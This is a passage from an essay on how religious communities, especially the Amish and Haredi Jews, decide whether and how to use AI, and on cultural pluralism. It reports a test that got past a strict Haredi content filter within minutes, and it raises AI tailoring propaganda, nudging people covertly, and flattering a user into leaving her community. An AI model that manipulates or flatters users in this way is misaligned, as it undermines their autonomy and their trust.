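Brian Boyd, who objected that the moral graph leaves a company in charge of the alternatives, recommends the Amish approach instead. In The New Atlantis, he borrows the word "Amistics" from Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves*, where it means a culture's choices about which technologies to adopt. Boyd wants communities to decide how they hope to live and then ask which uses of AI would help. Parents could ask what happens to a teenager who treats a chatbot as a friend. A college could ask what a student loses if she gets comments on her essay from an AI system instead of visiting the writing center.

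He thinks people have to answer such questions with their neighbors, because it is hard for a family to hold out alone. A girl without a phone has less to complain about if her friends don't have phones either. Senegalese families faced much the same problem over marriage, and the solution is similar.

The proposal is harder to carry out in communities that are less close-knit than the Amish. An Amish district is small, and its members have promised to accept its decisions. A suburban parish whose members meet for an hour on Sunday can offer advice about AI, but it can hardly tell an accountant to stop using it at work. Boyd admits that many people don't belong to any group coherent enough to decide, and says they will have to build one.

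### What religious leaders have ruled

Haredi Jews, often called ultra-Orthodox, have issued some of the strictest rules. In July 2025 the Karlin-Stolin Hasidic community barred teenagers from using AI on their own, and told adults to use it only for specific information they needed and never for questions of religious law, according to Israel National News. In February 2026 the rabbis of the larger Gur community went further and banned all dialogue with AI systems, even for work, according to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026). They still allow some supervised tools that produce an image or other output without a conversation. In their letter, the rabbis complained that many people had found in AI a convenient new friend.

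Other rabbis had explained their objections at a gathering in Lakewood, New Jersey, on January 4, where they planned a communal fast. Keene reports in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* that they feared people would get used to chatbots agreeing with them and lose the ability to deal with friction at home. They also value the effort of studying Torah for its own sake, which a man skips if he gets his Sabbath talk from a chatbot.

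Many Haredim use AI anyway. In an informal 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University, 94 percent of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used it at least weekly, and two-thirds asked it about religious law (NEWSru.co.il, *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ*, 2026). People who answer such surveys may be more comfortable with technology than their neighbors, so the true figures could be much lower.

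*The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026) gives more direct evidence of what the rabbis fear. The Israeli news organization Shomrim tested an AI model on a computer with the strictest Haredi filter and got around the restrictions in a few minutes. When the user was presented as a yeshiva student attracted to men, the model warned him about conversion therapy and encouraged him to think more independently of his community. The test shows that such advice can reach real students, but not how many of them have these conversations or act on them.

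Malki, now 21, had such conversations before leaving a Hasidic community. She was already thinking of leaving when her parents tried to marry her off quickly. She had grown up believing that everyone outside was monstrous, and she used AI to find out about work, relationships and how to tell her parents. She says she can't imagine having managed without it. Her community can reasonably say that an outsider helped it lose a member. But before that, she could hardly have refused the life her parents had planned, because she knew of no other that seemed bearable.

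NEWSru.co.il's *Искусственный интеллект сдал экзамен на раввина* (2026) reports that AI has already passed a test with questions from the Chief Rabbinate's own exams. But Rabbi Binyamin Chuta told Shomrim that he would object to an AI rabbi even if it never made a mistake, because an assistant lists every opinion on a question and people then choose the easiest, whereas he gives one ruling and doesn't mention the others.

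Many other leaders accept AI as a tool but deny it religious authority. *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch* (Amar, 2026) reports that Rabbi Aharon Harel uses it this way almost daily. The Alabama Baptists' missions board takes a similar position, according to *‘No machine bears the image of God’* (Yaffee, 2026). Jon Pils, a teacher in Kuwait, argues for Muslim participation "on our terms" in *Preserving Islamic Culture in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Traversing Tradition, 2025), which is an opinion essay, not a religious ruling. He fears that young Muslims will find it easier to ask a chatbot than an elder, and he recommends tools built by Muslims, community review boards, and discussion in homes and mosques.

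### An assistant that answers to the tradition

One way to use AI on a tradition's own terms is to build an assistant from its texts and put its authorities in charge. In 2025 representatives of Chabad, a Hasidic movement that is unusually open to technology, asked the computer scientist Moshe Koppel for a chatbot that draws on Jewish sources. The result, Rav Dicta, uses rabbinic literature to answer questions. Koppel intends it mainly for study and says it shouldn't replace a living rabbi. The Seventh-day Adventists are developing an assistant that will use only sources their church has verified, according to the Columbia Union Visitor.

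Such a system could entrench whoever is in charge now. Suppose a young woman asks her community's assistant whether she has to accept the husband her father has chosen. The Talmud tells a father to wait until his daughter has grown up and can say whom she wants. Medieval commentators on the same passage explain why families in their own time didn't wait. If the assistant followed Chuta's practice, it would give her the current rabbis' ruling and leave out the rest. She might then mistake one generation's policy for the whole tradition, and she couldn't argue with the system as she might with an aunt.

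Defenders can reply that leaders already have this power. Few young women can search the commentaries, and the men who can are often the ones making the rulings. Koppel wants to collect all the important Jewish books in one searchable place, which would let a young woman find the passage herself. This is a good reply as long as the authorities decide only which books belong to the tradition, include the opinions that lost, and don't restrict which passages she may see. A community could reduce the danger by letting its members vote on the assistant, as an Amish district votes on the Ordnung, and by letting them consult other systems.

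Companies can also ask members of a tradition for advice about a general assistant. Anthropic has asked religious leaders to help shape its AI's morals, and *Beware of trusting AI, we cannot afford to outsource our thinking*, an opinion piece in Christian Daily International, criticizes how it asked. Such advice might make the assistant more useful to believers, but the company would still decide how to use the advice.

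### Talking among themselves first

A tradition could also reflect in its own meetings before exchanging views with anyone else. Members of a district might spend a winter discussing, without AI, what they owe their children, and write down where they agree and disagree. They could then ask an AI assistant for objections and send people to talk with other communities. Boyd wants each tradition to have its own AI system, and suggests that these systems could then work together on disputed questions, guided by human representatives.

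The order matters because a conversation with an assistant can shift people's priorities, at least for a while. If members write down their views first, they can compare them with their views afterward and ask what changed their minds.

But a community that talks only to itself may keep its mistakes. The Catholic bishops of 1965, for example, learned much about religious freedom from the American constitution. Women or young people who keep quiet at meetings may also be left out of the written record, so they would need a safe way to speak. The community therefore has to talk with outsiders eventually, and members should be free to do so on their own sooner.

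### What refusal depends on

The Amish can decline so much partly because the state lets them. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that the state couldn't make Amish parents send their children to school after eighth grade. Justice William O. Douglas partly dissented because the Court hadn't asked what the children wanted. A government that required schooling until 18, with an AI tutor for every pupil, could end much of what makes the Amish distinctive without restricting their worship.

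The Amish also depend on customers who aren't Amish. Ems met a furniture maker whose buyers had moved all their ordering online. He found a service that turns emails into faxes, which saved his business and kept the internet out of his shop. Ian Wengerd, who employs about 30 people in metal fabrication, told New York Magazine that with only a fax machine and voicemail, "I'd have to shut my doors." If customers come to expect AI-written bids within minutes, districts will be free to forbid such bids only if their members can afford to lose the work.

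An individual who leaves after baptism may face shunning, which Ems says can be devastating. Amish children also get relatively little formal education to help them live elsewhere. So the 85 percent who join include both people who love the life and people who can't see how they would manage without it, and the figure doesn't show how many there are of each.

A group that abstained from a long reflection could lose much more than a contract. If the participants divided up land, energy and the right to settle other planets, it would have to live with the result. Leaving the Amish alone might require few resources at first, but if they kept doubling every twenty years, there would be about 431 million of them in 200 years, more people than now live in the United States. They almost certainly won't grow that fast for so long, but Ord would allow centuries for the reflection, and a promise to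 protect the farms they have today wouldn't provide for their great-grandchildren.

The participants could set land aside for the Amish, guarantee that they may join the talks later, and promise not to make decisions about their children's upbringing without their consent. A veto over every decision would go too far, since any small group could then stop everyone else from settling anything. But the Amish would have to trust the participants to keep these promises for centuries, and they would have no vote on a proposal to break them.

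### Many cultures, and the danger of one

In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) argues for a world of many self-governing cultures, an idea he takes from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. He would judge such a world by how well each culture passes on its way of life and how easily people and ideas can cross its borders. He wants it to do well on both, so that people could leave one community for another, or found a new one, without all the communities blending together.

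His main worry for small traditions is "monocultural takeover," in which one culture replaces all the others. This could happen by force, if one country used AI to dominate the world. One set of ideas could also spread better than its rivals without anyone planning it, or everyone could come to accept the same vision of a good society. AI could speed this up by tailoring propaganda to each person or nudging people so gently that they thought the change was their own.

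Communities might respond by closing their borders and filtering what their members read. In his essay, Aaron Aggarwal points out that these defenses also trap members, silence dissent and keep people from learning that they are wrong. He considers it an open question whether a defense can keep out manipulation while letting in honest arguments. The shared phone box is a small example of a selective defense, since it stops texts and videos but lets anyone call. It's much harder to design a filter that lets Malki find out about jobs but stops an assistant from flattering her into leaving.

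Ramsahoye wants to use AI systems as representatives of their cultures in a kind of world parliament. This might help the Amish if they chose and instructed their own representative. If others built one because the Amish had declined to take part, it could vote to give up their land based on a prediction of what they would want.

The plan also isn't neutral between traditions. Ramsahoye would require every community to let people leave, and would contain cultures that try to spread everywhere. The Amish could probably accept the second rule easily, because they seldom seek converts. Christians and Muslims who believe they have a duty to bring their faith to everyone would find it much harder to accept. Liberals who want every community to guarantee a right to leave are also trying to spread a norm everywhere.
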